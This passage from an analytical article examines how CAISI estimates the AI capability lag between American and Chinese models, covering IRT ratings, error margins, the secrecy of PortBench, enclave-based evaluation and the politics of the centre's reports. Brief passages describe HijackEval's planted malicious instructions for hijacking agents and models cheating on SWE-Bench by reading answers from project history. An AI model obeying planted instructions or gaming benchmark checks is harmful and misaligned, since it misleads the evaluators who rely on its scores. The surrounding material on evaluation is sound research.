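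| Benchmark | GPT-5 (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 92 | 97 |
| SMT 2025 | 92 | 96 |

V4 Pro did better than GPT-5 on all four, so something else must have made the two ratings so close. GPT-5 may have done better on PortBench, the hacking challenges or the abstract puzzles, but neither CAISI's 2025 table nor the DeepSeek report includes its scores on these. CAISI may also have changed its test settings between the two evaluations. In May it promised a fuller account of its method "in the near future", but in early December NIST's list of the centre's publications still did not include one.

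### Steps and straight lines

Companies release models at irregular intervals, and a Chinese model's rating rarely equals an American one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three ways to estimate the lag despite this. The tester can match the Chinese model to the American frontier model rated next above it, match it to the one rated next below, or fit a smooth line through each country's models and compare the lines.

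When a lag is estimated by matching with a single model, a trivial difference in ability can change it by months. In Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-5 has 150.0 points and GPT-5 Pro, released two months later, has 150.3. Suppose a Chinese company had released a model on the same day as V4 Pro, and we matched it with the American model scoring just above it. A score of 149.9 would match it with GPT-5, for a lag of eight and a half months, while 150.2 would match it with GPT-5 Pro, for a lag of six and a half. Most recent models in the index have a margin of error of about two points either way, which is too large to distinguish these two scores.

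CAISI also fits a straight line to each country's frontier models, which avoids the jumps. Its July report defines a frontier model as one whose ability exceeds that of every earlier model from the same country. The lines begin at the time of OpenAI's o1, when frontier models started to work through problems at length before answering.

It makes sense to begin there because progress sped up at about that time. Epoch AI finds that its frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first models with this kind of reasoning appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without it. Another Epoch AI analysis dates a 90 per cent acceleration to April 2024. But the rate could change again, and CAISI's shaded bands don't account for that, because they show only which straight lines are compatible with the data.

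The lines also rest on few models. CAISI's December 2025 and May 2026 reports give ability scores for only five Chinese models, three of them versions of DeepSeek's R1 and V3.1. With so few points, one unusually strong or late release can noticeably change a line's slope.

The definition of the frontier may also have changed. The caption to the July chart no longer limits the frontier to publicly released models, and the results table includes Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. If CAISI counted Mythos Preview as a frontier model, the American line would be steeper because of a model that was not publicly released.

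### Where the formula fits badly

CAISI gives each model a single ability, and so assumes that a stronger model has better odds on every task. Opus 4.6 is rated 199 points above V4 Pro, so apart from chance it should have beaten V4 Pro on every test, but it lost on four of the nine, including OTIS-AIME by five points. A single rating hides these losses, which matter to anyone who cares about one field more than the others.

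*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests, by contrast, that one ability may be enough for language models, because they all learn mainly by predicting text from the internet. It examines this on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. But CAISI's suite also includes long agent tasks, and developers now put much of their training into skills such as programming.

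CAISI says it chose the one-parameter version for its simplicity and "strong predictive performance". Any sensible formula will predict well across 35 models of very different ages, since old models fail most hard tasks and new ones solve most easy ones. Strong predictive performance across those models is therefore weak evidence that CAISI's version can place two recent models with different strengths within a few weeks of each other.

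The formula also treats all tasks as equally informative, although some separate strong models from weak ones well and others hardly do so at all. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes tasks on which even some very able models fail. The faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Verified could be like this. A two-parameter version of IRT adds a discrimination parameter *a* for each task, so that p = σ(a(θ − δ)). A faulty task with a low *a* then has little effect on the ratings. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of success from guessing, which suits multiple-choice tests such as GPQA-Diamond.

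Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted all three versions to the answers of about 100 small models on translated tests. The more complicated versions usually fitted better within a language, but their extra parameters carried over poorly to other languages. On school mathematics problems in 11 languages, the two-parameter version gave an agreement of 0.53 on which tasks were hardest, where 1 means an identical order in every language. Agreement on which tasks best separated stronger models from weaker ones was only 0.19. CAISI has about a third as many models from which to estimate such parameters, so its choice of the simple version is defensible.

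The formula treats each result as a success or a failure, but PortBench gives partial credit. CAISI doesn't explain how it enters PortBench's scores into the fit.

CAISI used IRT to estimate V4 Pro's hacking score from only some of the challenges. This is reasonable if the challenges it skipped resemble those it ran, but any error in the formula will carry over to the estimate. CAISI doesn't say whether it then put the estimated results back into the fit as if it had observed them, which would make the margin of error too small. Hacking has a fifth of the total weight, and CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only hacking test in V4 Pro's results.

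IRT also needs tasks to be independent, so that once we know a model's ability, its success on one task doesn't help predict its success on another. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows that this condition, together with a single ability and a simple total score, leads to the Rasch model, under which models that succeed on one task should be more likely to succeed on every other. A task that strong models tend to fail and weak ones tend to solve is therefore suspect. The tasks in SWE-Bench Verified are probably not fully independent, because a model that knows one of the benchmark's 12 software projects well is likely to do well on many of that project's tasks. The 489 tasks would then provide less evidence than 489 independent ones, and a margin of error that ignores this would be too narrow.

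### What the margin of error covers

CAISI helped to write the guidance in NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is its expected performance on all the similar questions that the test could have contained.

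Generalised accuracy has the wider margin of error, because the model might have done better or worse on another set of questions. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy. A government that wants to know how good a model is at science, rather than how well it answers those 198 questions, needs generalised accuracy.

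CAISI's tables show why the distinction matters. The usual formula for the standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a proportion and n is the number of questions. For V4 Pro's 90.4 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, the formula gives 2.1 points, which matches CAISI's figure. For a score of 96.4 per cent on the 55 problems of the PUMaC mathematics test, it gives 2.5 points, but CAISI reports 1.3. The formula would give 1.3 points for 220 problems, which suggests that CAISI made four attempts at each problem and counted every attempt as a separate problem. Repeated attempts show how consistent a model is on those 55 problems, but much less about how it would do on others. If the score is used to estimate accuracy on similar problems, its standard error is probably between 1.3 and 2.5 points.

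Keller and colleagues recommend generalised linear mixed models, statistical methods that treat each question's difficulty as a random draw from a wider population. The Rasch model can be written as one of these. In their tests on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks, the approach often gave narrower margins of error than simple averages while still accounting for the choice of questions.

The approach can also reveal oddities in a test. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty the question writers assigned to each question was only weakly related to how hard the models found it. On two other tests, the models had the same average score of about 83 per cent, but they were consistent on each question in one and erratic in the other. A plain average would not show this difference.

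Even a correct margin of error for generalised accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the test, not the decision to include abstract puzzles or leave out long documents. So V4 Pro's ±28 points can be a fair estimate of sampling error but a poor guide to how much the eight-month figure would change under another reasonable set of tests.

### Tasks that are harder for one side

Test designers say a task shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for one group than for another of equal overall ability. A mathematics question about baseball, for example, may be harder for pupils who don't know the rules. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes the related idea of measurement invariance, which means that test items measure the same thing in every group. Without it, a comparison between the groups is not valid.

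PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, checks each question country by country. If a question behaves differently in one country, PISA's statisticians can give it a separate difficulty there or leave it out of that country's results. The common scale depends on the questions that behave the same way across countries.

A question can show DIF and still be fair. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, studied 42,180 questions written for American state school tests. Many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor topics that the tests were meant to cover, and a group may know less about one of those topics. Similarly, if Chinese models do worse on hacking tasks than American models of equal overall ability, deleting those tasks would hide a real weakness.

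Dhar and colleagues have applied the method to language models, with languages as the groups. To align each language's scale with English, they used as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank changed least across languages. They then looked for other questions that had become unusually hard or easy in translation. The instability came from particular questions rather than from a uniform shift across a whole language. Among 250 mathematics problems, a question's rank typically varied by about 49 places between languages, but this ranged from 3 to 92 depending on the question.

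A test of DIF between Chinese and American models would work in a similar way and could help detect contamination. If Chinese developers had trained on SWE-Bench Verified more than American developers had, its tasks would look unusually easy for Chinese models of a given ability. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) calls the use of DIF across model families "still nascent". CAISI's two reports do not mention such a test, and its 35 models may be too few for a reliable one.

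A rough version is possible with two models of similar ability, V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.4 mini at 749. They scored the same in hacking and within three points of each other on both software tests. In mathematics V4 Pro was ahead by three to seven points. DIF in mathematics would produce this pattern, but two models can't represent two countries, and GPT-5.4 mini is an unusually small choice for the American side.

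### The 2.7 per cent gap

One of the most widely quoted figures for the gap between American and Chinese models comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which states that the gap "has effectively closed" and that the top American model led by 2.7 per cent in March 2026. The percentage is based on Arena ratings given in the chapter, which were 1,503 for Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. The difference of 39 points is 2.7 per cent of 1,464.

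This percentage has no useful meaning, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary, as it is on CAISI's. Arena could add or subtract any number from all its ratings without changing a single prediction about who would win a vote. The "gap" would change completely:

| Change to all ratings | Opus 4.6 | Dola-Seed-2.0 | Difference | "Gap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1,000 | 2,503 | 2,464 | 39 | 1.6% |
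| None | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 2.7% |
| Subtract 1,000 | 503 | 464 | 39 | 8.4% |
| Subtract 1,400 | 103 | 64 | 39 | 61% |

Dividing GPT-5.5's CAISI rating by V4 Pro's would put GPT-5.5 58 per cent ahead. That figure is meaningless, for the same reason that 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10.

On Arena's chess-style scale, a 39-point lead implies that Opus 4.6 would win about 56 per cent of the votes between the two models, leaving out ties. That margin is small, so Stanford HAI is right that the two models were close on Arena. But Arena measures which answers visitors prefer, so the result gives little reason to think that the countries are equally close in hacking or long software projects.

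The percentage also depends on which model's rating is used as the divisor. The AI Index puts the lead of the best closed model over the best open-weight one at 3.3 per cent in its highlights and 3.4 per cent in the text. Dividing the 49-point difference by the higher rating gives 3.3 per cent, and dividing it by the lower rating gives 3.4 per cent.

Press reports then compare the percentage with figures in other units. The Next Web (2026) writes that the gap "has collapsed to 2.7%" from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures are differences in benchmark scores, so the comparison greatly exaggerates the change. A China Daily article cites the 2.7 per cent for March 2026 alongside Bloomberg Intelligence's figures of 15 per cent earlier in the year and 9 per cent in May. A gap measured on one scale is very unlikely to have been 15, 2.7 and 9 per cent within a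 few months, and the article doesn't explain how Bloomberg calculated its figures.

### Looking back and catching up

A lag in months is easier to interpret, but it looks back, and readers often take it for a forecast. How long Chinese developers will need to reach today's American level is a separate question, and the answer depends on their own speed. If the gap is G points, American models improve by s points a month and Chinese models by c points a month, then:

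- lag = G / s
- time for China to reach today's American level = G / c
- time for China to draw level with the moving American frontier = G / (c − s), if c is larger than s

The table uses the 460-point gap and the American rate of 54 points a month. The Chinese rates are invented.

| Chinese points per month | Lag now | Time to reach today's American level | Time to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
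| 40 | 8.5 months | 11.5 months | never |
| 54 | 8.5 months | 8.5 months | never |
| 70 | 8.5 months | 6.6 months | 29 months |

China could be eight and a half months behind whether it is falling further behind, keeping pace or catching up. The slopes of the two countries' lines show which is happening. The Decoder read CAISI's May chart as showing a widening gap, but the slope of the Chinese line is the part of the chart based on the fewest models.

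The same gap in points can also correspond to different lags in months. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about eight points apart, but OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart. When the best models improve faster, a lag of the same length means a larger difference in ability.

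A lag in months can be a misleading forecast of how long catching up will take. GPT-5.5 had just extended the American frontier when CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind that frontier. Yet the Chinese company Moonshot roughly matched GPT-5.5 with Kimi K3, released 12 weeks after it, possibly with help from Claude's answers. K3 has 157.3 points in Epoch AI's index and GPT-5.5 has 158.7, a difference well within the margin of error. By the time K3 came out, the American frontier had advanced further, with Anthropic's Fable 5 at 162.5.

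## Private benchmarks built by governments

Half of the gap CAISI measured between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from two benchmarks whose tasks the public can't read. With CAISI's five fields weighted equally, GPT-5.5 leads by 20 points on average. PortBench, one of the two software tests, contributes 3.4 of those points, and ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, contributes 6.6. Without these two benchmarks, the average lead would be about 13 points.

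The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-2, and CAISI built PortBench. Some press accounts wrongly describe CTF-Archive-Diamond, the hacking test, as private too. The mistake is understandable because CAISI developed the test and its May chart shows it beside the two private ones. But the May report lists only two held-out tests of ability, and in July CAISI called CTF-Archive "public". The error matters because the gap is widest in hacking, at 39 points. Outsiders can inspect the challenges, but the models may already have seen them.

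By July, ARC-AGI-2 was no longer in the results table, which left PortBench as the only hidden test of ability. CAISI keeps three more benchmarks private, but they measure security and safeguards. In HijackEval, an agent works with invented emails, calendars and documents in which testers have planted malicious instructions. The second benchmark consists of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, and the third of sensitive questions about biology. A published list of dangerous questions could help people who want to do harm, which is another reason for secrecy. But with only 30 cyberattack requests, the standard error would be about nine percentage points if a model complied with half of them.

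### How PortBench works

CAISI gives the model the source code of a command-line tool, a program that people operate by typing commands. The model has to rewrite the tool in another programming language, and it can work until it finishes or uses up its token budget. CAISI then runs hidden test cases on the new program, and the score is the percentage of them that the program passes.

*RepoMod-Bench* (2026), a public benchmark of similar design, illustrates such a task, though PortBench may differ in its details. The original program is in one folder, and the model builds its version in another. The instructions require identical behaviour and output for every command and option, and the new program must build without errors. The test cases stay outside the model's working area until grading, so the model can't read them and write a program that just prints the expected answers. For a tool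 that counts words, a test case might run the new program on a sample file and check that it prints the right number.

This design avoids one of the main faults of SWE-Bench Verified, whose automatic tests sometimes check for details that the task description leaves out. In a translation task, the original program serves as the description, and the model can read all of it. Grading also doesn't require an AI judge. But comparing outputs can fail a good translation because, for example, it lists files in a different order or words an error message differently.

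Partial credit also makes the score harder to interpret. A model that scores 44 per cent might have translated nearly half the tools perfectly and failed completely on the rest, or it might have produced a flawed version of every tool. The first model would be much more useful to a software company than the second.

### What CAISI has disclosed

For PortBench, CAISI has published the scoring rule, the scaffold, the token budget, the models' scores with standard errors, and a one-sentence description of the benchmark. In May 2026 CAISI said it would release an in-depth description "in the future", but NIST's list of the centre's publications did not include one in early December.

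The two reports don't name the tools or the programming languages, give the number of tasks or show an example. They also don't explain how CAISI checked the test cases. The standard errors do at least put a limit on the benchmark's size. For scores between 0 and 1 with an average of p, the variance can't exceed p(1 − p), so the number of independent results is at most

n = p(1 − p) / (standard error)²

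V4 Pro scored 43.8 per cent on PortBench, with a standard error of 5.4 points. If CAISI calculated the error in the usual way, the score is based on at most about 84 independent results, and fewer if many translations passed some test cases and failed others. SWE-Bench Verified, by comparison, has 489 tasks.

CAISI's scoring rule uses the "maximum" percentage of test cases passed, which could mean the best of several attempts or the best version of the program within one attempt. Taking the best of several attempts would help erratic models more than consistent ones, so it could change the measured gap between rival countries' systems.

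CAISI calls PortBench uncontaminated, but outsiders can't confirm that. If CAISI built it from existing open-source tools, models may have been trained on the originals, and perhaps on someone else's translation of them. Keeping the list of tools secret wouldn't prevent this. If CAISI's staff wrote the tools themselves, the claim is much stronger. In May CAISI also called ARC-AGI-2 "uncontaminated", although that set is only semi-private.

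### Secrecy and its costs

Governments have a strong reason to keep their benchmarks secret, because both American and Chinese models have memorised material from public tests. Developers can't train on tasks they have never seen. A government also can't undo publication, so once it publishes a good test, it has to build another.

Keeping a benchmark secret gives less protection against developers training on imitations of its tasks. An American or Chinese developer that wants a better PortBench score can generate thousands of translation exercises, and *RepoMod-Bench* provides a ready-made format for them.

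The main drawback of secrecy is that it stops outsiders from finding mistakes, which CAISI's own experience suggests they are good at. NIST describes how the public archive of SWE-Bench runs allowed outsiders to measure the effect on results after somebody discovered that models could read answers in the project history. CAISI also learned from other testers' published records that, unlike them, it had been running SWE-Bench Verified with internet access. Outsiders can't make such a comparison with PortBench.

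CAISI has reviewed its own tests with some success. While searching its records for cheating, it noticed that its instructions for CVE-Bench, a hacking test, forbade models to look up any additional information, even though CAISI considered it legitimate to download the target's source code. It rewrote the rule and also decided to run programming tests entirely offline. Internal review therefore partly answers the objection, but it works less well for faults that the builders don't recognise, and it does nothing to reassure readers abroad who doubt CAISI's motives.

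Some readers may suspect that PortBench favours American models, which could happen unintentionally. For example, if the builders tried out draft tasks on American models and removed the ones that went wrong, the remaining tasks would suit those models. CAISI doesn't describe how it selected tasks, so readers can't rule this out directly.

The scores are indirect evidence against the suspicion that the test favours American models in general. The American model GPT-5.4 mini scored slightly lower than V4 Pro, and GPT-5.5's 17-point lead over Anthropic's Opus 4.8 was nearly as large as Opus 4.8's 19-point lead over Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The test could still favour particular kinds of model, such as OpenAI's largest.

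A hidden test is also easier to trust when the result is inconvenient for the tester. CAISI had warned that DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack, but less than a year later, none of the publicly known attacks it tried on GLM-5.2 in HijackEval succeeded. CAISI had little to gain from inventing that result, so the result deserves more confidence than an equally opaque one that showed a Chinese model failing.

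### Who can see the tasks during a test

Testing a model can expose the tasks. CAISI runs Chinese open-weight models itself, so their developers learn nothing from the test. But it reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through an API, a connection to computers that another company runs, and in a PortBench run it has to send the tool's source code over that connection. The American developer, or a cloud company acting for it, could in principle keep a copy.

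OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the risk of disclosing "the test" to "the tested". OpenMined is a non-profit that makes software for computing on data that stays secret, so it has an interest in stressing this problem, but its description is accurate.

The hidden test cases are probably safer than the tasks. If CAISI keeps them outside the model's workspace, as *RepoMod-Bench* does, they never pass through the API. But a developer with the source code could write its own test cases by running the original tool, then train its next model on the same translations.

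Outside testers usually rely on a company's promise to protect their test prompts. According to Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, contracts and "zero-logging protocols", under which the company doesn't record the prompts, have long kept such prompts confidential. Isaac, Messing and Lum were writing for Google DeepMind, which makes such promises itself. An outside tester can't easily verify that a company has kept no record. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' privacy particularly poorly.

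The protections on PortBench are unknown. CAISI must have some arrangement with OpenAI and Anthropic, because in July it tested versions of their models with the safety filters switched off, which ordinary customers can't get. Neither CAISI report states whether the companies logged the prompts, how long they could keep them or whether they had agreed not to train on them. CAISI also doesn't specify whether the developers or other companies ran the cloud services.

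The possible effect on the result is easier to estimate. Suppose OpenAI had obtained a random share of PortBench's tasks and GPT-5.5 had passed every test case on them. Its 78 per cent would then overstate its ability, and its score on the remaining tasks would be lower:

| Share of tasks leaked | GPT-5.5's score on the rest | Lead over V4 Pro (44%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 34 points |
| 10% | 76% | 32 points |
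| 20% | 73% | 29 points |
| 40% | 63% | 19 points |
| 61% | 44% | none |

A leak could have produced the whole gap only if it was very large and the training on it was perfect. Opus 4.8 did barely better on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6, which is some evidence against a leak at Anthropic, because a newer model trained on collected PortBench tasks should have gained more. The two reports include no equivalent pair of OpenAI models. The asymmetry is a weakness in the procedure, but it is unlikely to have decided the result.

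Keeping PortBench private may matter more for which models CAISI can test. CAISI can run it on a closed-weight Chinese model, such as ByteDance's leading models, only if it sends the tasks to the company's servers or the company hands over the model. Avoiding Chinese companies' servers protects the test but limits the comparison to Chinese models that anyone can download, which may not include the best Chinese model on a given date.

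### Ways to audit a hidden test

A tester can explain how it built a test while keeping the tasks secret. CAISI could publish PortBench's languages, number of tasks, selection rules and checks on the test cases without revealing any of the tools. This would take little effort and would answer several of the objections above. CAISI promised roughly this in May, and it recommends much the same to others, since NIST advises testers who can't publish their records to at least share their settings and review methods.

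NIST also suggests publishing data on a representative subset of tasks. Experts could then look for unfair test cases, although developers would learn the format. The tester has to choose the subset at random, because it could otherwise publish only its best tasks. A small sample is also weak evidence of quality. If a tenth of all tasks were faulty, a random sample of ten would contain at least one faulty task only 65 per cent of the time. Even if experts found no faults in ten tasks, a quarter of the benchmark could still be faulty.

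A cryptographic fingerprint would prove that the tester hadn't changed the test. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard program, called a hash function, computes from a file. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. CAISI could publish PortBench's fingerprint before testing a model. When it later released the tasks, anyone could run the same program on them to confirm that CAISI had used those tasks. With a separate fingerprint for each task, CAISI could release a few tasks at a time.

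CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite before it saw V4 Pro's results. A dated fingerprint would let outsiders check that claim for the hidden part of the suite, but neither of CAISI's reports contains one. A fingerprint wouldn't show whether the tasks are good, though, and outsiders couldn't check it until CAISI released them. A dishonest tester could also publish fingerprints of several versions and later reveal the one with the most convenient result, so testers have to name a single version before each evaluation.

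Outside auditors could examine the tasks without publishing them. *TRUCE* (2024), which presents a system for private benchmarking, treats auditing as a separate problem from secrecy, because hiding a dataset doesn't ensure its quality. The British government's AI Security Institute would be a practical choice of auditor for PortBench, since CAISI already works with the institute and uses its software. But a British auditor would reassure American allies more than Chinese readers. A Chinese auditor would be more convincing on national bias, though CAISI is very unlikely to invite one. Each additional person who sees the tasks also makes a leak more likely.

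Retiring a test and publishing it lets anyone check it. If CAISI released the PortBench tasks it used in May, researchers could rerun V4 Pro, whose weights are public, look for faulty test cases, and see whether the performance gap remains with a different scaffold or a larger token budget. By then the models would be out of date, and policymakers might already have acted on the result. CAISI would also need to run several models on both the old and new tests to keep the scores comparable. Still, this is the most complete remedy available, and models improve so quickly that a hidden test may lose its value within a year or two anyway.

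### Secure joint computation

None of these methods stops an American developer from seeing the tasks during a test. Secure joint computation is meant to prevent this. In March 2026 CAISI (2026) announced a research agreement with OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping the model, the data or the benchmark confidential. The announcement mentions OpenMined's software, PySyft, but not PortBench, and gives no date for using the method in a published evaluation. The July report on GLM-5.2 still describes ordinary API access to the American models.

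The most practical version relies on an enclave, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator can't read. The developer and the tester agree on the program that will run there. The computer's chip then issues a signed statement that the enclave contains exactly that program. Once both sides have checked the statement, the developer sends the encrypted model, the tester sends the encrypted questions, and the enclave runs the model on the questions. The tester gets the answers without seeing the model's weights, and the developer doesn't see the questions.

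*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an early trial in 2024 in which OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute showed that the parts could work together. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions, so neither side risked exposing confidential material.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, in which Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own unreleased prompts, and AVERI, another outside evaluator, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group.

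PortBench would be harder to run this way. The published accounts of the August test describe sets of prompts, whereas a PortBench run involves many steps in which the model edits files and runs programs. All of that would have to happen inside the enclave or pass through it in encrypted form. The August test ran on Google's cloud, so although the testers didn't have to trust Google's promise to delete the prompts, they did have to trust the hardware and Google's implementation of the enclave. Running a model inside an enclave adds little overhead, according to *TRUCE*. Purely cryptographic methods, which don't depend on trusted chips, are slower, but *TRUCE* describes them as workable.

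An enclave makes the comparison fairer by protecting PortBench from OpenAI and Anthropic, but even a perfect one wouldn't help outsiders judge whether the tasks are sound. For that, CAISI would have to combine the enclave with an audit or a later release of the tasks.

### The Chinese state-backed tests

Chinese institutions face the same choice between secrecy and openness. The Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes the software behind its OpenCompass platform, so anyone can repeat its tests on public benchmarks, but the platform's leaderboard also uses unreleased questions. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institute, runs the FlagEval platform, which also mixes public questions with its own unpublished ones.

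Chinese state institutions don't always rate American models below Chinese ones. CAICT, the industry ministry's institute behind the FangSheng test system, reported that Chinese models trailed foreign ones in reasoning.

The objections to PortBench apply to these platforms wherever a score depends on unreleased questions. A foreign reader can't tell whether the questions are sound, whether the marking is fair or whether the selection favours Chinese models. Questions about Chinese law, history or literature would legitimately favour those models, but only someone who can read the test can tell how many it contains. OpenCompass is easier to check than PortBench in one respect, because outsiders can inspect its software and reproduce the public part of its results.

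Access to the other country's models is a bigger problem for Chinese testers than for CAISI. CAISI can download most leading Chinese models and run them privately. The best American models are closed, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer them in mainland China. A Chinese institute that wants to test them generally has to use an overseas account or an intermediary. This exposes the hidden questions to more parties, and an intermediary could send back answers from a cheaper model. A low score for an American model on a Chinese leaderboard is therefore weak evidence unless the tester explains how it accessed the model.

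Chinese testers also have to protect their questions from Chinese companies, several of which keep their best models closed. The industry ministry's planned national safety benchmark could make this harder, because its organisers are recruiting companies to help build it, and companies that write the questions can't take the test blind. The organisers could let each company contribute only to parts on which it won't be tested, or have independent experts write a reserved set of questions.

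## Who decides what is tested and what is published

An evaluator can mislead readers by publishing only some of its evaluations, even if each one is sound, just as a developer can flatter its model by reporting only some tests. Suppose a government office accurately compares ten Chinese models with American ones and finds that the first lags by one month, the second by two, and so on up to ten, for an average of five and a half months. Readers will see an average lag of eight months if the office publishes only the five longest lags, and three months if it publishes only the five shortest.

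Statisticians call this publication bias. Readers couldn't detect it by checking the five published reports, which contain no errors, or by repeating the tests, even on a larger scale. They would have to know that the other five evaluations existed. Medical researchers deal with the problem by registering trials before they begin, so that a missing result is at least visible. NIST's public list includes only the evaluations CAISI has published, so it wouldn't reveal any that it didn't publish.

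### CAISI's mandate and Lutnick's announcements

CAISI must both measure the competition with China and help America win part of it. Its mandate is set out under its new name on NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre must assess American and adversary systems and "the state of international SI competition", where "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. It must also represent American interests abroad and work with other NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

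These duties don't strictly conflict. Standards are agreed rules for building and testing products, so an office could promote American ones and still report honestly that a Chinese model was better. But such a report would make promoting those standards harder, and foreign readers have reason to wonder whether the office would publish it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek report that September, he announced that "American AI dominates". According to MeriTalk, he added that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

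"Dominates" fairly describes some of the results. CAISI's table from December 2025 includes the strongest models from that report. The better of the American models GPT-5 and Opus 4 beat DeepSeek V3.1 on each of the table's eight tests. The lead was 33.5 points on Cybench, a hacking test, but only 1.2 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of the tests, two in mathematics and one in science.

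In 2026 Lutnick wrote that CAISI's latest report showed that Moonshot's Kimi K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models". His claim was closer to the evidence, but it left out that UK AISI and CAISI had tested only hacking and had called their results preliminary. Lutnick also credited the American lead to the country's innovators and technologists, but a hacking test can't establish why one model is better than another.

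### CAISI in 2026

Three people led CAISI between April and August 2026. The White House removed the first, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, says observers attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall took over, and CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. Later that month, the Department of Commerce removed the part of its website describing CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without saying why.

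On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for hacking ability, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of these officials, according to Gizmodo's summary. CAISI was expected to continue testing models for internal use.

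Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter of 26 June addressed to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser. He asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). One of his arguments, that published findings help all researchers, applies to any result. Another is that CAISI's work on DeepSeek's security flaws helps American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms, but CAISI could satisfy that argument by publishing only negative findings about Chinese models.

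The pause was short for Chinese models. CAISI (2026) finished assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released the results on 17 July. The full report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so someone was still editing it on the day of release. The joint report on Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, only a week after the model came out. Officials may have lifted the order, made exceptions or never meant it to cover Chinese models. The 11 weeks between the V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 reports were not unusual, since CAISI's earlier reports on Chinese models had come about 10 and 20 weeks apart.

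News of Fall's resignation came on 20 July, between the two reports and about three months after Fall started. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director of CAISI as well.

The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) then published a letter to Lutnick, dated 13 August, from their senior member, Ro Khanna. Khanna asked him to justify the changes of leadership and the halt to publication, and asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. The letter is careless in places. It describes Fall first as having resigned and later as ousted. It also asks why the White House had blocked reports like the one on GLM-5.2, but doesn't mention that CAISI had published that report in July.

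On 17 September CAISI published an assessment of the hacking ability of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. CAISI found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

The last change was to the centre's name, from CAISI to CAISSI, and it followed a wider federal policy. Trump said at the end of September that he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence" (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’*, 2026). According to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026), the federal government had adopted the term by mid-November, though some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate. The new name does not reflect a new mission. The centre's first duty, to be the industry's main contact in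 government for testing and research, has the same wording as in NIST (2025), except that "SI" replaces "AI".

Since the GLM-5.3 assessment, the centre has published advice on handling incidents during model training and evaluation, and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much AI improves what people can do. It is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027. As of early December, NIST listed no newer comparison of Chinese and American models. The two reports after the one on GLM-5.2 concentrated on hacking, so the six-month lag reported in July is still CAISI's latest overall figure.

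### DeepSeek-R1 and the missing censorship scores

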